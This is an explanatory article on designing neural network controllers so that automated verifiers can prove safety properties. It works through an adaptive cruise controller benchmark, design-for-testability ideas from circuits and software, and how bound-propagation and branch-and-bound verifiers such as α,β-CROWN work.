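# Designing Neural Controllers for Automated Verification: What Carries Over from Design for Testability

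## Neural controllers and what a verifier proves about them

A neural controller is a trained neural network that reads measurements of a physical system and chooses the system's next action. Researchers have trained such controllers to fly small drones, advise pilots on avoiding other aircraft and keep a car a safe distance from the one ahead. The networks learn from examples or trial and error, and this training does not guarantee how they will behave in situations outside that experience. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino et al., 2026) lists poor generalisation to unfamiliar conditions, opacity and vulnerability to deliberately altered inputs among the main weaknesses of learned controllers.

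People had similar worries about software when it moved into safety-critical jobs. One response was formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program meets a stated requirement. A verifier is a program that attempts such proofs automatically. Verifiers can now handle some neural controllers but not others, and success depends heavily on how engineers built the controller. Circuit designers and programmers have long built circuits and programs so that faults are easy to find, a practice they call design for testability. The corresponding idea for neural controllers is design for verification, which means choosing a structure that a verifier can prove something about.

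### A network and the car it steers

A feedforward network turns a list of numbers into another list of numbers, layer by layer. Each neuron in a layer multiplies every number from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the sum through an activation function. A very common activation function is ReLU, which returns max(0, z), so it leaves a positive sum unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) gives a minimal example, a network that computes max(0, 2x + 1). For x = 3 the result is 7. For x = −3 the sum is −5, so the result is 0. The graph of this function is two straight pieces that meet at a corner. A large ReLU network also computes a piecewise linear function, with many more pieces. After training, the weights stay fixed, and the network is a long formula without loops.

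The example throughout is an adaptive cruise controller from ARCH-COMP, a yearly friendly competition among verifiers. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest edition. The controller is meant to hold a car at a set speed while keeping a safe distance from a lead car. Its network has five layers of 20 ReLU neurons each, with 1,821 weights and constants in total. The five inputs are the set speed, the desired time gap to the lead car, the car's own speed, the distance between the two cars and their relative speed. The output is an acceleration command.

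Control engineers call the physical system under control the plant. Here the plant is the pair of cars, and for each of them the equations of motion relate position, speed v and acceleration a in the usual way, with one addition:

a′ = −2a + 2c − 0.0001v²

The prime means rate of change, c is the acceleration command, and the last term is air drag. A car's acceleration therefore approaches the commanded value with a lag of about half a second.

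Every 0.1 seconds the network receives fresh measurements and issues a command, which stays in force until the next sample. The command changes the car's motion, which changes the next measurements, so the controller and plant form a closed loop. Two of the network's five inputs, the set speed and the time gap, stay constant during the scenario, so only three of its inputs carry changing information about a plant with six state variables. The sampling is as much a part of the system as the weights are. In one of the competition's benchmarks, three tools prove that a pendulum controller meets its requirement when it acts every 0.05 seconds, but the same network violates that requirement if its output is updated continuously.

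The property to prove concerns a braking manoeuvre. The lead car receives a command of −2 metres per second squared, and for the next five seconds, which is 50 decisions by the network, the distance between the cars must never fall below 10 metres plus 1.4 times the following car's speed. At 30 metres per second that comes to 52 metres. The property has to hold for every start within these ranges:

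| Quantity at the start | Lead car | Following car |
|---|---|---|
| Position (m) | 90 to 110 | 10 to 11 |
| Speed (m/s) | 32 to 32.2 | 30 to 30.2 |
| Acceleration (m/s²) | 0 | 0 |

This scenario is mild. The cars start at least 79 metres apart. If the following car held a steady 30.2 metres per second, the gap would shrink by about 12 metres as the lead car braked, and would end about 15 metres above the limit. The network could violate the property only by speeding up when it should not. All four tools in the 2026 competition prove that it never speeds up enough to do this, although immrax analyses the loop with continuous instead of sampled feedback.

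### Testing and verification

A tester would pick some starting points from the table, simulate five seconds from each and check the gap. Four quantities vary, so trying a hundred values of each takes 100 million runs and still leaves the points in between unchecked. A verifier analyzes the whole set at once. Albarghouthi writes such requirements as a precondition on the input and a postcondition on the result. The property holds if every input that satisfies the precondition leads to a result that satisfies the postcondition. For the cruise controller, the precondition is that the start lies within the ranges in the table above, and the postcondition is the rule about the gap. A single counterexample, meaning a start within those ranges from which the gap becomes too small, refutes the property.

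A middle course is falsification, a deliberate search for a counterexample. It is good at finding bugs, but as Manganaris and colleagues note, it offers a weaker guarantee than verification, since the search can miss a counterexample that exists.

A controller can perform well in simulation and still fail verification. In *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) trained a network to steer a simulated Zeppelin around obstacles in gusty wind. After 1.4 million training steps, it completed a 30,000-step evaluation run without a crash, and they expected the proof to succeed, or nearly succeed. Instead, their verifier found potentially unsafe actions across large parts of the input space. The simulator had drawn gusts uniformly at random, so dangerous sequences almost never occurred. Someone who believed that real wind behaves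 like the simulated wind might still accept the controller, but the test result did not reveal its dependence on that assumption.

### The network alone and the closed loop

Many properties concern the network alone. A well-studied example comes from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its designers proposed compressing a very large table of turn advisories into neural networks. Albarghouthi quotes one of the standard requirements on these networks, that the score for "do nothing" must stay below 1,500 when the other aircraft is slow and more than 55,947 feet away and one's own aircraft is fast. Checking this requires only the network and a range of inputs, without any model of the physics.

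A requirement of that kind for the cruise controller might be that the command is negative whenever the gap is short and closing. Proving this would be reassuring, but it wouldn't show whether the car brakes hard enough or early enough, which depends on the lag, the drag and the 49 other decisions. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, complain that most of the literature on ACAS Xu proves properties of the networks, while the system's purpose is to avoid collisions. They analysed the closed loop and found collisions.

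The verdict can also change with the plant model while the network stays the same, so a claim that a network is safe needs to name the plant. Tran, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *NNV*, analysed a cruise controller of the same shape in a harsher scenario, with a braking command of −5 and slower lead cars. On a simplified plant without drag, their tool proved the controller safe when the lead car started at 27 metres per second or more, and found violations below that. When they added drag, the controller failed at every starting speed they report, although the drag term changes a car's acceleration by less than 0.05 metres per second squared at 30 metres per second. They attribute the change to the drag, since they had trained the network on the simplified plant. But the first model also runs in discrete time and the second in continuous time, so the drag may not be the whole explanation.

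The two kinds of problem have separate competitions. VNN-COMP covers networks on their own (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*), and ARCH-COMP covers closed loops. The networks in ARCH-COMP 2026 are small, with at most about a thousand neurons, whereas VNN-COMP includes image classifiers with 17 or more convolutional layers.

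A proof about the loop usually covers only a limited time as well. A guarantee that a car will keep its distance for five seconds is not enough for a driver, and Teuber and colleagues point out that the safety of a cruise control should not depend on the length of the trip. Their method avoids this limit by first proving, with conventional mathematics, that any controller obeying certain rules keeps the plant safe forever. A verifier then only has to show that the network obeys those rules. A property of the network alone can therefore establish the safety of the loop, provided that someone has already proved that the rules keep that plant safe.

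### Proved, violated, unknown

A verifier is sound if it never proves a false property, and complete if it always reaches an answer given enough time.

Users cannot do without soundness, and the scoring at VNN-COMP reflects this. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, no answer earns 0, and a wrong answer loses 150. Even when a method is sound, the program that implements it can contain bugs, so the competition includes 100 artificial problems with known answers to catch verifiers' errors.

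Completeness is harder to achieve, and a complete method can take a very long time to reach an answer. Early analyses of the ACAS Xu networks took from seconds to days per property, and some never finished. For closed loops, there may be no complete method available. The 2020 version of NNV could compute exactly which states a loop can enter only if the plant's equations were linear, which rules out the cruise controller because the drag term contains v².

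In such cases, verifiers compute a set that certainly contains every state the loop can enter, and probably some that it cannot. Suppose the true gap after five seconds always lies between 60 and 90 metres, and the minimum allowed is 50. If the computed range is 55 to 95 metres, the property is proved. If it is 45 to 105, the verifier cannot determine whether the gap can really fall below 50 or its bounds are just too loose. When the computed range crosses the limit like this, NNV runs simulations (1,000 in the cruise-control study). If one of them breaks the limit, the answer is "violated". Otherwise the answer is "unknown", which is also the practical result when a complete verifier runs out of time.

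For a designer, "unknown" is arguably the worst of the three answers because it gives much less to work with than a violation does. The controller may be dangerous, or it may be safe but impossible to certify. A violation gives the designer something to repair. For example, Teuber and colleagues found that their own cruise-control network, which is different from the ARCH one, chose unsafe actions on about 3% of its inputs. They retrained it, starting about 13% of the training runs inside the regions that the verifier had flagged. After two rounds they could prove it safe for a trip of any length, except at very small distances, where they suggest an emergency brake as a backup.

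The second possibility occurs in practice. In one ARCH benchmark, a neural network must bring a quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, to a set altitude and hold it there. Simulations suggest that the controller is correct, but the tool JuliaReach returns "unknown" unless the starting ranges are shrunk a hundredfold, from ±0.4 to ±0.004. Two other tools prove the property for the full ranges. CORA takes 33 seconds, and CROWN-Reach takes almost an hour after splitting the starting set into 1,024 pieces. The controller was therefore safe, but a team with only JuliaReach could not have shown it. On another benchmark, a spacecraft docking manoeuvre, simulations also suggest that the controller is correct, but no tool has produced a proof or a counterexample.

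One remedy is better verifiers, which keep improving. The other is to change the controller, and there is good reason to think this can work. Two networks can compute the same function and still differ in how hard they are to verify. For one VNN-COMP benchmark, the proposers rewrote networks in a way that made proofs about them harder without changing what the networks compute. Training also affects how hard a network is to verify. In an ARCH task where a robot must drive around an obstacle, two networks have the same layers and the same job, but the first learned from single points and the second from whole sets of states. CORA takes 412 seconds to verify the first and just over 2 seconds to verify the second. JuliaReach fails on the first and verifies the second in under 8 seconds.

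Such changes can have drawbacks. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Control Systems Using Guaranteed Neural Network Model Reduction* (2023) describes replacing a cruise controller of five layers of 20 neurons with a network of two layers of five for the proof. The smaller network approximates the original with a stated precision of 1.0234, and the proof has to allow for that error. This is a sizeable allowance on an acceleration command in a scenario where the lead car brakes at 2 metres per second squared. Which design choices let a verifier return an answer instead of "unknown", and what are their drawbacks?

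## What design for testability means in circuits, software and neural networks

Long before anyone tried to verify a neural network, engineers were designing circuits to be easier to test. As chips grew more complex in the 1970s, testing them became expensive, and designers began to plan for the test while they were still drawing the circuit. *State-of-the-Art Assessment of Testing and Testability of Custom LSI/VLSI Circuits* (Breuer and Carlan, 1982), a survey for the US Air Force, quotes a definition of design for testability as deliberate effort during design to make sure that testers can check a product thoroughly, at little cost, and can trust the result.

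### Circuits: reaching the stored state

Suppose that a wire inside a chip is stuck at 0. To detect this, a tester has to find inputs that would normally put a 1 on the wire, and the wrong value then has to affect one of the chip's output pins. Circuit engineers call the first requirement controllability and the second observability. The output of an eight-input NAND gate, for example, is hard to control because it is 0 only when all eight inputs are 1, which is just one of the 256 possible input patterns. An early formula that rates controllability from 0 to 1 gives this output a rating of 1/128.

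Memory makes a circuit much harder to test, because its behaviour then also depends on bits stored from earlier inputs. A 32-bit counter that starts at zero needs about two billion clock ticks before its top bit becomes 1. A tester who can only use the counter's normal inputs has to wait that long to check that the top bit works.

Scan design solves this by giving the tester direct access to the stored bits. The designer adds logic to each memory element so that, when a control line switches the chip to test mode, all the elements form one long chain. The tester shifts a chosen state into the chain bit by bit, switches the chip back to normal mode, applies an input pattern and lets the clock tick once. The circuit computes its output and next state. The tester then returns the chip to test mode, shifts the new state out and compares both the output and the new state with the correct values.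 Setting the counter's top bit now takes 32 ticks. The rest of the circuit behaves like one without memory, and engineers already had efficient ways of generating tests for such circuits.

The extra logic for scan typically adds 5 to 10% to the circuit, and testing is slow because the bits move one at a time. In 1982, Breuer and Carlan considered scan unsuitable for designs with more than a few hundred memory elements. Still, scan adds less logic than some alternatives. Breuer and Carlan also describe a design for circuits without memory in which at most 3n + 4 patterns detect every stuck wire, where n is the number of inputs. A circuit with 20 inputs needs at most 64 patterns, compared with about a million for an exhaustive test, but the design requires too many gates to be practical for most purposes.

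Scan tests look for manufacturing faults. A chip that passes them matches its design, but the design may still be wrong.

### Software: Freedman's definitions

Freedman (1991), in *Testability of Software Components*, adapted both ideas to programs and changed their meaning somewhat. In his sense, a component is observable if its output depends on its declared inputs alone, so that the same inputs always give the same output. It is controllable if every value in its declared output type is the result of some input. (Control engineers use the same two words for properties of a plant, which are different again.)

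One of his examples is a function that multiplies its input by a global variable, which other parts of the program can change. Given the input 3, it returns 0 when the variable is 0 and 6 when the variable is 2. This function is not observable, and a tester who knows only about the declared input will get conflicting results from the same test. Another function returns the remainder when its input is divided by 3. It is observable, but it is not controllable if the programmer declared its output as any non-negative integer, because it returns only 0, 1 or 2. A tester could waste a lot of time looking for an input that makes it return 7.

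Freedman calls a component with both properties domain testable. Most components are not domain testable as written, and he describes two repairs, called extensions. The first turns hidden state into a declared input, so F(x) becomes F(x, g) = x·g and the tester chooses g. This is roughly the software equivalent of scan in a chip. The second narrows the declared output to the values that actually occur, which for the remainder function are 0, 1 and 2. He warns that the tested component may then differ from the deployed one.

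He also proposes a measure of how much hidden state there is. If n hidden inputs can take |T₁|, …, |Tₙ| different values, then

Ob = log₂(|T₁| × … × |Tₙ|)

This is the number of extra yes/no inputs that would carry the same information. An observable component scores 0, and each additional point doubles the number of cases in an exhaustive test. Freedman applies the measure to a procedure that prints a character at a position that depends on the current column (30 values), line (66), page (10) and output file (2). These have 39,600 combinations, so Ob is about 15.3. Freedman reports 21.7 because he also counts the 84 possible characters, even though the character was already a declared input.

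Freedman ran an experiment with eight undergraduates to find out whether testable specifications save time. Each student first translated a poorly specified text formatter into another programming language and tested it for 15 known errors. The students then redesigned the program and tested it again. Four wrote domain-testable specifications for the redesign and four did not. Since some students work faster than others, Freedman divided each student's redesign time by their translation time. The ratio averaged 0.73 with testable specifications and 0.99 without.

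This is weak evidence because the groups were tiny, the students recorded their own hours, and Freedman does not report how many errors each group found. One student in the second group had a ratio of 1.4. Without that student, the group's average drops to 0.86 and the difference between the groups shrinks by about half.

### Side effects, coupling and modularity

Freedman's global variable is an example of a side effect, which occurs when a component depends on or changes something outside its declared inputs and outputs. A function that adds 1 to a counter elsewhere in the program also has a side effect.

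Coupling is the degree to which analysing one part of a system requires analysing another. If a module relies on five others, a tester must write stand-ins for all five before testing it alone. Side effects often cause coupling, but two parts can be tightly coupled without them, for instance if one works correctly only when the other's output has a particular form.

Modularity means dividing a system into parts with clear interfaces, so that people can check each part separately and combine the results. Some processors consist of identical slices, each handling one bit of a number. Breuer and Carlan describe a slice that 114 test patterns can check completely, under certain assumptions about possible faults. A processor with any number of these slices still needs only 114. The tester can apply most of the patterns to all slices at once, and for the rest applies one pattern to the even-numbered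 slices and another to the odd-numbered ones. This works because the slices are identical and only a few wires connect each to its neighbours.

*A survey on software testability* (Garousi, Felderer and Kılıçaslan, 2018) covers 208 papers. Observability came up most often, in 101 of them, followed by controllability in 82. The most common remedy, in 22 papers, was to restructure code to make it easier to test. These counts reflect what researchers consider important, but they don't measure how large the effects are, and the studies that estimate effects do not always agree. Most of those that the survey discusses find that coupling makes testing harder, but one statistical model gives coupling a weight of +0.97, which would mean that more coupling makes software easier to test.

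### Easy to test or easy to prove

Testability has several definitions, and *A measurement framework for object-oriented software testability* (Mouchawrab, Briand and Labiche, 2005) compares some of them. The IEEE, an engineering standards body, defines it by how easily people can set test criteria and carry out the tests. The software researchers Voas and Miller define it as the probability that a program will fail on its next test run if it contains a fault.

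Both definitions of testability are about running the program, whereas verifiability means that a verifier can prove a property for every input. A program can have one without the other. Suppose a program gives a wrong answer for one of four billion inputs. By Voas and Miller's definition, its testability is close to zero, since a random test will almost certainly miss the fault. But if the fault is in a branch that begins "if x equals 123,456,789", a verifier may find it immediately.

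The reverse also happens. Freedman discusses a well-known function of whole numbers, F(x), that returns x − 10 if x is above 100 and F(F(x + 11)) otherwise. Anyone can run it, and it returns 91 for every x up to 100. But this is far from obvious from the code, and proving it requires induction.

Programmers who need proofs have therefore accepted limits on how they write code. One example is SPARK, a restricted version of the programming language Ada for highly reliable software. AdaCore's *Language Restrictions* gives the rules and the reasons for them. Most expressions must be free of side effects, because otherwise the result could depend on the order in which the computer evaluates them. Two names may not refer to the same variable, because a change to one would then also change the other. Pointers, which hold memory addresses, must follow strict rules about which of them may change a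 given piece of memory. According to AdaCore's *Applying SPARK in Practice*, full support for pointers and parallel tasks would make this kind of verification infeasible, because of either the limits of current technology or the effort required of users. AdaCore plans to revisit the restrictions as verification technology improves.

*The Power of Ten* (Holzmann, 2006) is a shorter set of rules for safety-critical programs in C. Every loop must have an upper limit that a tool can prove. Functions may not call themselves, even indirectly, and should be no longer than about 60 lines, so that people can understand and verify each one as a unit. The code should average at least two assertions (checks for conditions that should never occur) per function. Holzmann also discourages switches that include or leave out code when the program is compiled, because ten switches can produce 1,024 versions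 of the program.

Some of these rules also help testers, but others mainly help with proofs. For example, a loop that always stops in practice gives a tester no trouble, but a verifier may need an upper limit on its iterations. Holzmann's last rule goes furthest in this direction. If an analysis tool gives a false warning about correct code, the programmer should rewrite the code until the tool accepts it. Holzmann reports "encouraging results" from trials at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory but gives no figures.

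### Freedman's definitions applied to a network

The cruise controller from ARCH-COMP is already observable in Freedman's sense. Its weights are fixed and it keeps no memory between samples, so the same five inputs always produce the same acceleration command, and Ob is 0. Recurrent networks carry hidden state from one step to the next, so the same inputs can produce different outputs. The cruise controller is also easier to inspect than any chip. For any input, an engineer can read or overwrite the value of each of its 100 neurons without anything like a scan chain.

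Few ordinary programs are this free of side effects, which is an advantage because a verifier can treat the network as one fixed formula. But the formula can still be very hard to analyse, as it was for the ACAS Xu networks, which also have no hidden state.

Freedman's definitions can't explain this difficulty because they depend only on which outputs go with which inputs. Any two networks that compute the same function therefore get the same score, including the original and rewritten networks from VNN-COMP, even though those differ in how hard they are to verify.

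Controllability raises a different problem. Suppose that the designers declare the controller's output as any acceleration between −10 and +10 metres per second squared. If the network never uses that whole range, the controller is not controllable, and Freedman's repair is to declare the exact range instead. A ReLU network is a continuous function. If each input varies over an interval, the network's single output therefore takes every value between its minimum and its maximum. Writing N for the network and X for the set of inputs, the exact range is

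[min N(x), max N(x)] for x in X

so the designers only have to find two numbers.

Finding them is itself a verification problem. Anyone who knows that the maximum is 1.8 also knows that the command never exceeds 2. Conversely, anyone with a verifier that can answer such questions can find the maximum by repeated halving. They first ask whether the command ever exceeds 0, then whether it ever exceeds 5 (if yes) or −5 (if no), and so on. Eleven answers locate the maximum to within about 0.01. *Deep Learning & Software Engineering* (Devanbu, Dwyer and colleagues, 2020) accordingly lists a method for computing output ranges among verification techniques for networks.

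The same problem already appears in Freedman's paper. He makes the function that returns 91 controllable by declaring that its output is never below 91. The declaration is correct, but he could rely on it only because others had analysed the function.

A feedforward controller has no hidden state, which programmers often have to work hard to achieve, yet it can still be very hard to verify. This is the central puzzle in applying design for testability to neural controllers. Making the network controllable would require the kind of analysis that a good design is supposed to make easier.

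Much of the difficulty comes from coupling between neurons. Take a tiny network that computes

max(0, x) − max(0, x − 1)

for x between 0 and 2. The first neuron's output ranges from 0 to 2 and the second's from 0 to 1. Someone who looked at them separately would conclude that the difference lies between −1 and 2. In fact it always lies between 0 and 1, because both neurons read the same x. To get the right answer, an analyst has to consider them together. In the cruise controller, each neuron after the first layer reads all 20 neurons in the layer before it. Devanbu and colleagues name this high degree of coupling as one reason why many software engineering techniques do not directly apply to neural networks.

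Setting neurons directly, as a scan chain sets memory elements, does not solve this. An engineer could set the first neuron to 0 and the second to 1, which would make the output −1, but no input produces that combination. This would hardly matter in a chip test, since a part that fails in an unusual state is still broken. A proof about a controller has to cover all the combinations that real inputs can produce, and it may fail if it also covers many that they can't.

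### Early advice for networks

Two early publications discuss designing networks for verification. The first, by Kuper, Katz and colleagues (2018), in *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks*, proposes working on better verifiers and on more verifiable networks at the same time. Without activation functions, a network would be a set of linear equations, which standard methods handle easily. Each ReLU adds a choice between two cases, on and off, much as each of Holzmann's switches does. Until shortly before, verifiers of the type that they use had managed only networks of fewer than ten neurons. Their own verifier, Reluplex, puts off splitting into cases for as long as possible and can handle much larger networks. They also give designers five pieces of advice:

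| Advice | Reason or evidence in 2018 |
|---|---|
| Use a smaller network | Smaller networks are generally easier to verify |
| Prefer many narrow layers to a few wide ones | Their own initial experiments, without figures |
| Split one network into a family of smaller ones | This made the ACAS Xu networks easier to verify |
| Use piecewise linear activation functions such as ReLU | Attempts with sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped function, scaled far less well |
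| Use low-precision arithmetic | Such networks are simpler and smaller |

Smaller networks, piecewise linear functions and low precision are all forms of simplicity. Splitting a network into a family is a form of modularity. The preference for narrow layers has no obvious counterpart in software.

The list is best read as a set of hypotheses, because it comes from a three-page report on work in progress and some of the evidence is thin. For example, Kuper and colleagues don't say whether the deep and wide networks they compared had the same number of neurons or performed equally well. The developers of ACAS Xu split their network because of hardware constraints, so easier verification was a side benefit. Kuper and colleagues acknowledge that a smaller network may be less accurate, but they point out that networks that are easier to verify also tend to run faster and use less memory and power.

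The second publication is a report by Devanbu and colleagues from a 2019 workshop funded by the US National Science Foundation. They note that no verifier can handle every program, but researchers still worked on verifiers because a useful tool only has to handle the programs people actually write. Some researchers went further and restricted how people write programs, and the report cites work on SPARK and Holzmann's rules as examples. The report suggests doing the same for networks, whose designers had so far focused mainly on accuracy. It lists the question of which architectures make verification easier or harder as an open research need.

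Devanbu and colleagues also hope that verifiers will be able to divide networks into parts, since nobody expects to verify a large program all at once. The layers are the natural candidates. But while a programmer usually decides what a software module should do and can write this down, training sets the numbers that pass from one layer to the next, and normally nobody has stated what those numbers should be.

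## Why neural networks are expensive to verify

Nobody has stated which numbers may pass from one layer of a network to the next, so a verifier has to compute a range of possible values for every neuron and for the output. It then checks whether the output's range satisfies the property. Computing some range is easy, but making it narrow enough to prove the property takes a lot of computation.

A network with one input x and two ReLU neurons, A and B, is enough to show how this works:

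A = ReLU(x)

B = ReLU(x − 0.5)

y = A − 2B

The task is to prove that y ≤ 0.6 for every x from −1 to 1. The property is true because y is 0 up to x = 0, rises to 0.5 at x = 0.5 and falls back to 0 at x = 1. This is easy to see on a graph, but nobody can draw the graph of a network with five inputs, so a verifier has to prove the property without one.

### Interval bounds

The simplest method passes ranges forward through the network. Since x lies between −1 and 1, A lies between 0 and 1. The sum x − 0.5 lies between −1.5 and 0.5, so B lies between 0 and 0.5. Within these ranges, A − 2B is largest when A = 1 and B = 0, which gives y ≤ 1.

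This bound is too high to prove the property because the intervals are computed for each neuron separately, which loses the information that both neurons depend on the same x.

### Linear relaxation

A verifier can keep that information by describing each neuron with straight lines in x instead of a fixed range. Let z be the pre-activation, the sum that enters a ReLU neuron, and suppose z lies between l and u. If l is at least 0, the neuron is always on and its output is z. If u is at most 0, the neuron is always off and its output is 0. In both cases the neuron is called stable, and one straight line describes it exactly.

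If l is negative and u is positive, the neuron is unstable and its graph has a corner. The smallest convex region that contains the graph is a triangle with three sides:

ReLU(z) ≥ 0

ReLU(z) ≥ z

ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

The triangle is widest at z = 0. For l = −1 and u = 1, it allows an output of up to 0.5 there, although the true output is 0.

Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, explain how a verifier can use such lines quickly. It keeps the upper side of the triangle and replaces the two lower sides with a single line, ReLU(z) ≥ αz, which is valid for any slope α from 0 to 1. Then it works backwards from the output. In the example, y contains +A, so an upper bound on y needs the upper line for A, which is (x + 1)/2. It contains −2B, so it needs the lower line for B, which is α(x − 0.5). Together they give

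y ≤ (x + 1)/2 − 2α(x − 0.5) = 0.5 + α + (0.5 − 2α)x

For x between −1 and 1, the right-hand side is at most 0.5 + α + |0.5 − 2α|. Setting α = 0 gives 1, which is no better than the interval bound, and α = 1 gives 3, which is much worse. The best choice is α = 1/4, which cancels the x terms and gives y ≤ 0.75.

That is still above 0.6, and no other choice of lines helps. At x = 0.5 the triangles allow A = 0.75 and B = 0, so 0.75 is the best bound that relaxing each neuron separately can give.

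In a deeper network, the verifier repeats the substitution layer by layer until only the inputs remain. It also needs l and u for every hidden neuron, which it can get by treating each neuron in turn as the output. According to Li and colleagues, one backward pass takes about as long as computing a gradient during training and gives much tighter bounds than intervals.

### Branch and bound

When the bound is too loose, the verifier can use branch and bound, which splits the problem into cases and bounds each one separately. Here it can split on whether A is off or on.

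If A is off, x is at most 0. Then x − 0.5 is at most −0.5, so B is off too and y = 0. If A is on, x lies between 0 and 1 and A equals x exactly. Only B still needs a relaxation, and

y ≤ x − 2α(x − 0.5) = α + (1 − 2α)x

With α = 1/2 this gives y ≤ 0.5. Both cases are below 0.6, which completes the proof.

B became stable in the first case without being split. *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* (2024) describes a verifier that looks for such neurons in each case, because each one it finds is one fewer neuron it might have to split.

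If the property had concerned only inputs from 0 to 1, A would have been stable from the start and the verifier would have needed no split at all:

| Range computed for y | x from −1 to 1 | x from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | −1 to 1 | −1 to 1 |
| Best linear relaxation | −0.5 to 0.75 | 0 to 0.5 |
| True range | 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 |

The verifier can also prove the property with intervals by repeatedly halving the range of x, but this takes six pieces, compared with two for linear relaxation. Tighter bounds therefore mean fewer splits, and much of the research on verifiers concerns how to divide time between computing bounds and splitting.

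### α,β-CROWN

The leading tool at present is α,β-CROWN, which came first in VNN-COMP in both 2025 and 2026. A team at the University of Illinois leads its development. Ladner and colleagues reproduce the team's description of its parts:

| Part | What it does |
|---|---|
| CROWN and auto_LiRPA | Carry linear bounds backwards through the network |
| α | Adjusts the slopes of the lower lines to tighten the bounds |
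| β | Brings the conditions of each case into the bounds |
| GCP-CROWN and BICCOS | Add cutting planes, which are constraints that link several neurons |
| GenBaB | Extends branch and bound to functions other than ReLU |
| Mixed integer programming | Gives smaller networks to an exact solver, together with the bounds already found |

The example shows why the tool needs β. Suppose the verifier splits on B instead of A and keeps the ranges it had computed before. In the case where B is on, x is at least 0.5 and B equals x − 0.5, so

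y ≤ (x + 1)/2 − 2(x − 0.5) = 1.5 − 1.5x

Over the original range of x, the bound y ≤ 1.5 − 1.5x reaches 3 at x = −1, but this case includes only inputs with x ≥ 0.5. Since x − 0.5 is never negative here, the verifier can add β(x − 0.5) to the right-hand side for any β ≥ 0, and the bound stays valid. With β = 1.5, the x terms cancel and the bound becomes y ≤ 0.75.

The bound of 0.75 is much better than 3, but no better than the bound before the split. The case where B is off also gives 0.75, because the looseness comes from A. A verifier that recomputes A's range in each case gets a bound of 0.5 in both, but this takes extra computation. In a large network, a poor choice of split can double the number of cases and barely improve the bound.

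Cutting planes let a verifier reuse results from cases it has already settled. *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (2025) introduced BICCOS, a tool that does this. If a combination of neuron states was enough to settle one case, BICCOS adds a constraint that rules out that combination in all the others.

α,β-CROWN tries cheap methods before expensive ones. For control problems, Li and colleagues recommend starting with a search for a counterexample, which follows the network's gradient from many starting points. If that finds nothing, the tool computes bounds without splitting, and only if these fail does it begin branch and bound. It can split on the inputs instead of the neurons, cutting the input set into smaller boxes, and a graphics processor can bound tens of thousands of boxes at once.

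### What drives the cost

The total work is roughly the number of cases multiplied by the work of bounding one case. Bounding a case means going through every layer, so that work grows with the size of the network. The number of cases can grow much faster, because each unstable neuron may double it, so a network with k unstable neurons can need up to 2^k cases. *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability* (2018) therefore suggests that a network of 1,000 ReLU neurons with 100 unstable ones is probably much easier to verify than one with 200 neurons that are all unstable. It proposes training networks to have fewer unstable neurons.

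The rewritten networks in VNN-COMP use this effect to make verification harder while computing the same function as the originals. *Destabilizing Neurons to Generate Challenging Neural Network Verification Benchmarks* (Li and Nguyen, 2025) describes the method. In its example, a neuron's pre-activation z lies between 3 and 7, so the neuron is always on. It is replaced with two neurons that compute ReLU(z − 4.5) and ReLU(4.5 − z). A third neuron subtracts the second from the first and adds 4.5, which gives back z. Both new neurons are unstable because they switch at z = 4.5. The small network in the example goes from 2 unstable neurons to 4, and from 4 possible on/off combinations to 16.

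On one set of digit classifiers, this change made verification more than five times slower on average. On two sets of larger networks, some problems that had taken less than 120 seconds remained unsolved after 1,200. The rewritten networks also have more neurons and an extra layer, so instability may not explain the whole slowdown.

Whether a neuron is unstable depends on the input set as well as the weights. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) reports tests on networks with 2,068 ReLU neurons in total. As the share of inputs that could vary increased, the average number of unstable neurons rose from 17 to 36, then 83, then 406.

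An unstable neuron does not force a split if its triangle is narrow enough. In the worked example, if x ranges from −0.25 to 1, A is still unstable, but its triangle is narrower and the relaxation gives exactly y ≤ 0.6. A looser requirement can also avoid a split. If the designers had asked for y ≤ 0.8, the relaxation would have proved it for the full range of x. A controller that stays well within its limits is therefore easier to verify than one that only just meets them.

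Looseness also accumulates from layer to layer. Suppose the next layer contains a neuron that computes ReLU(y − 0.6). This neuron is always off, because y never exceeds 0.5. But a verifier that has only the bound y ≤ 0.75 must allow pre-activations up to 0.15, so it treats the neuron as unstable and adds another triangle. The wider ranges then make more neurons in later layers look unstable. In a closed loop, the errors also carry over from one time step to the next.

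Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, build networks that exploit this weakness. One type contains pairs of neurons that receive the same sum s with different constants added, and computes

ReLU(s + b) − ReLU(s + c), with b > c

The difference ReLU(s + b) − ReLU(s + c) can never be negative when b ≥ c, because ReLU never decreases. But if s ranges from −1 to 1, b is 0.5 and c is −0.5, relaxing the two neurons separately gives a lower bound of −0.125. A verifier may therefore have to split many such pairs into cases to prove a property that a person can prove in one line.

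The number of inputs limits how many on/off combinations can really occur. The cruise controller's 100 ReLU neurons have 2^100, or about 10^30, combinations on paper. With a single varying input, however, a layer of 20 neurons can switch at no more than 20 points, which divide the input range into at most 21 pieces. Each later layer can divide every existing piece into at most 21 again. More inputs allow many more pieces:

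| Varying inputs | Most pieces from one layer of 20 | Upper limit for five layers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 4 million |
| 2 | 211 | 4 × 10¹¹ |
| 3 | 1,351 | 4.5 × 10¹⁵ |
| 5 | 21,700 | 4.8 × 10²¹ |

These are upper bounds, and a trained network may have far fewer pieces. They still show one advantage controllers have over image classifiers: the cruise controller has three varying inputs, while an image has thousands. Splitting on the inputs also works best when there are few of them, since halving the range of each of three inputs makes 8 boxes, while halving 100 ranges makes about 10^30.

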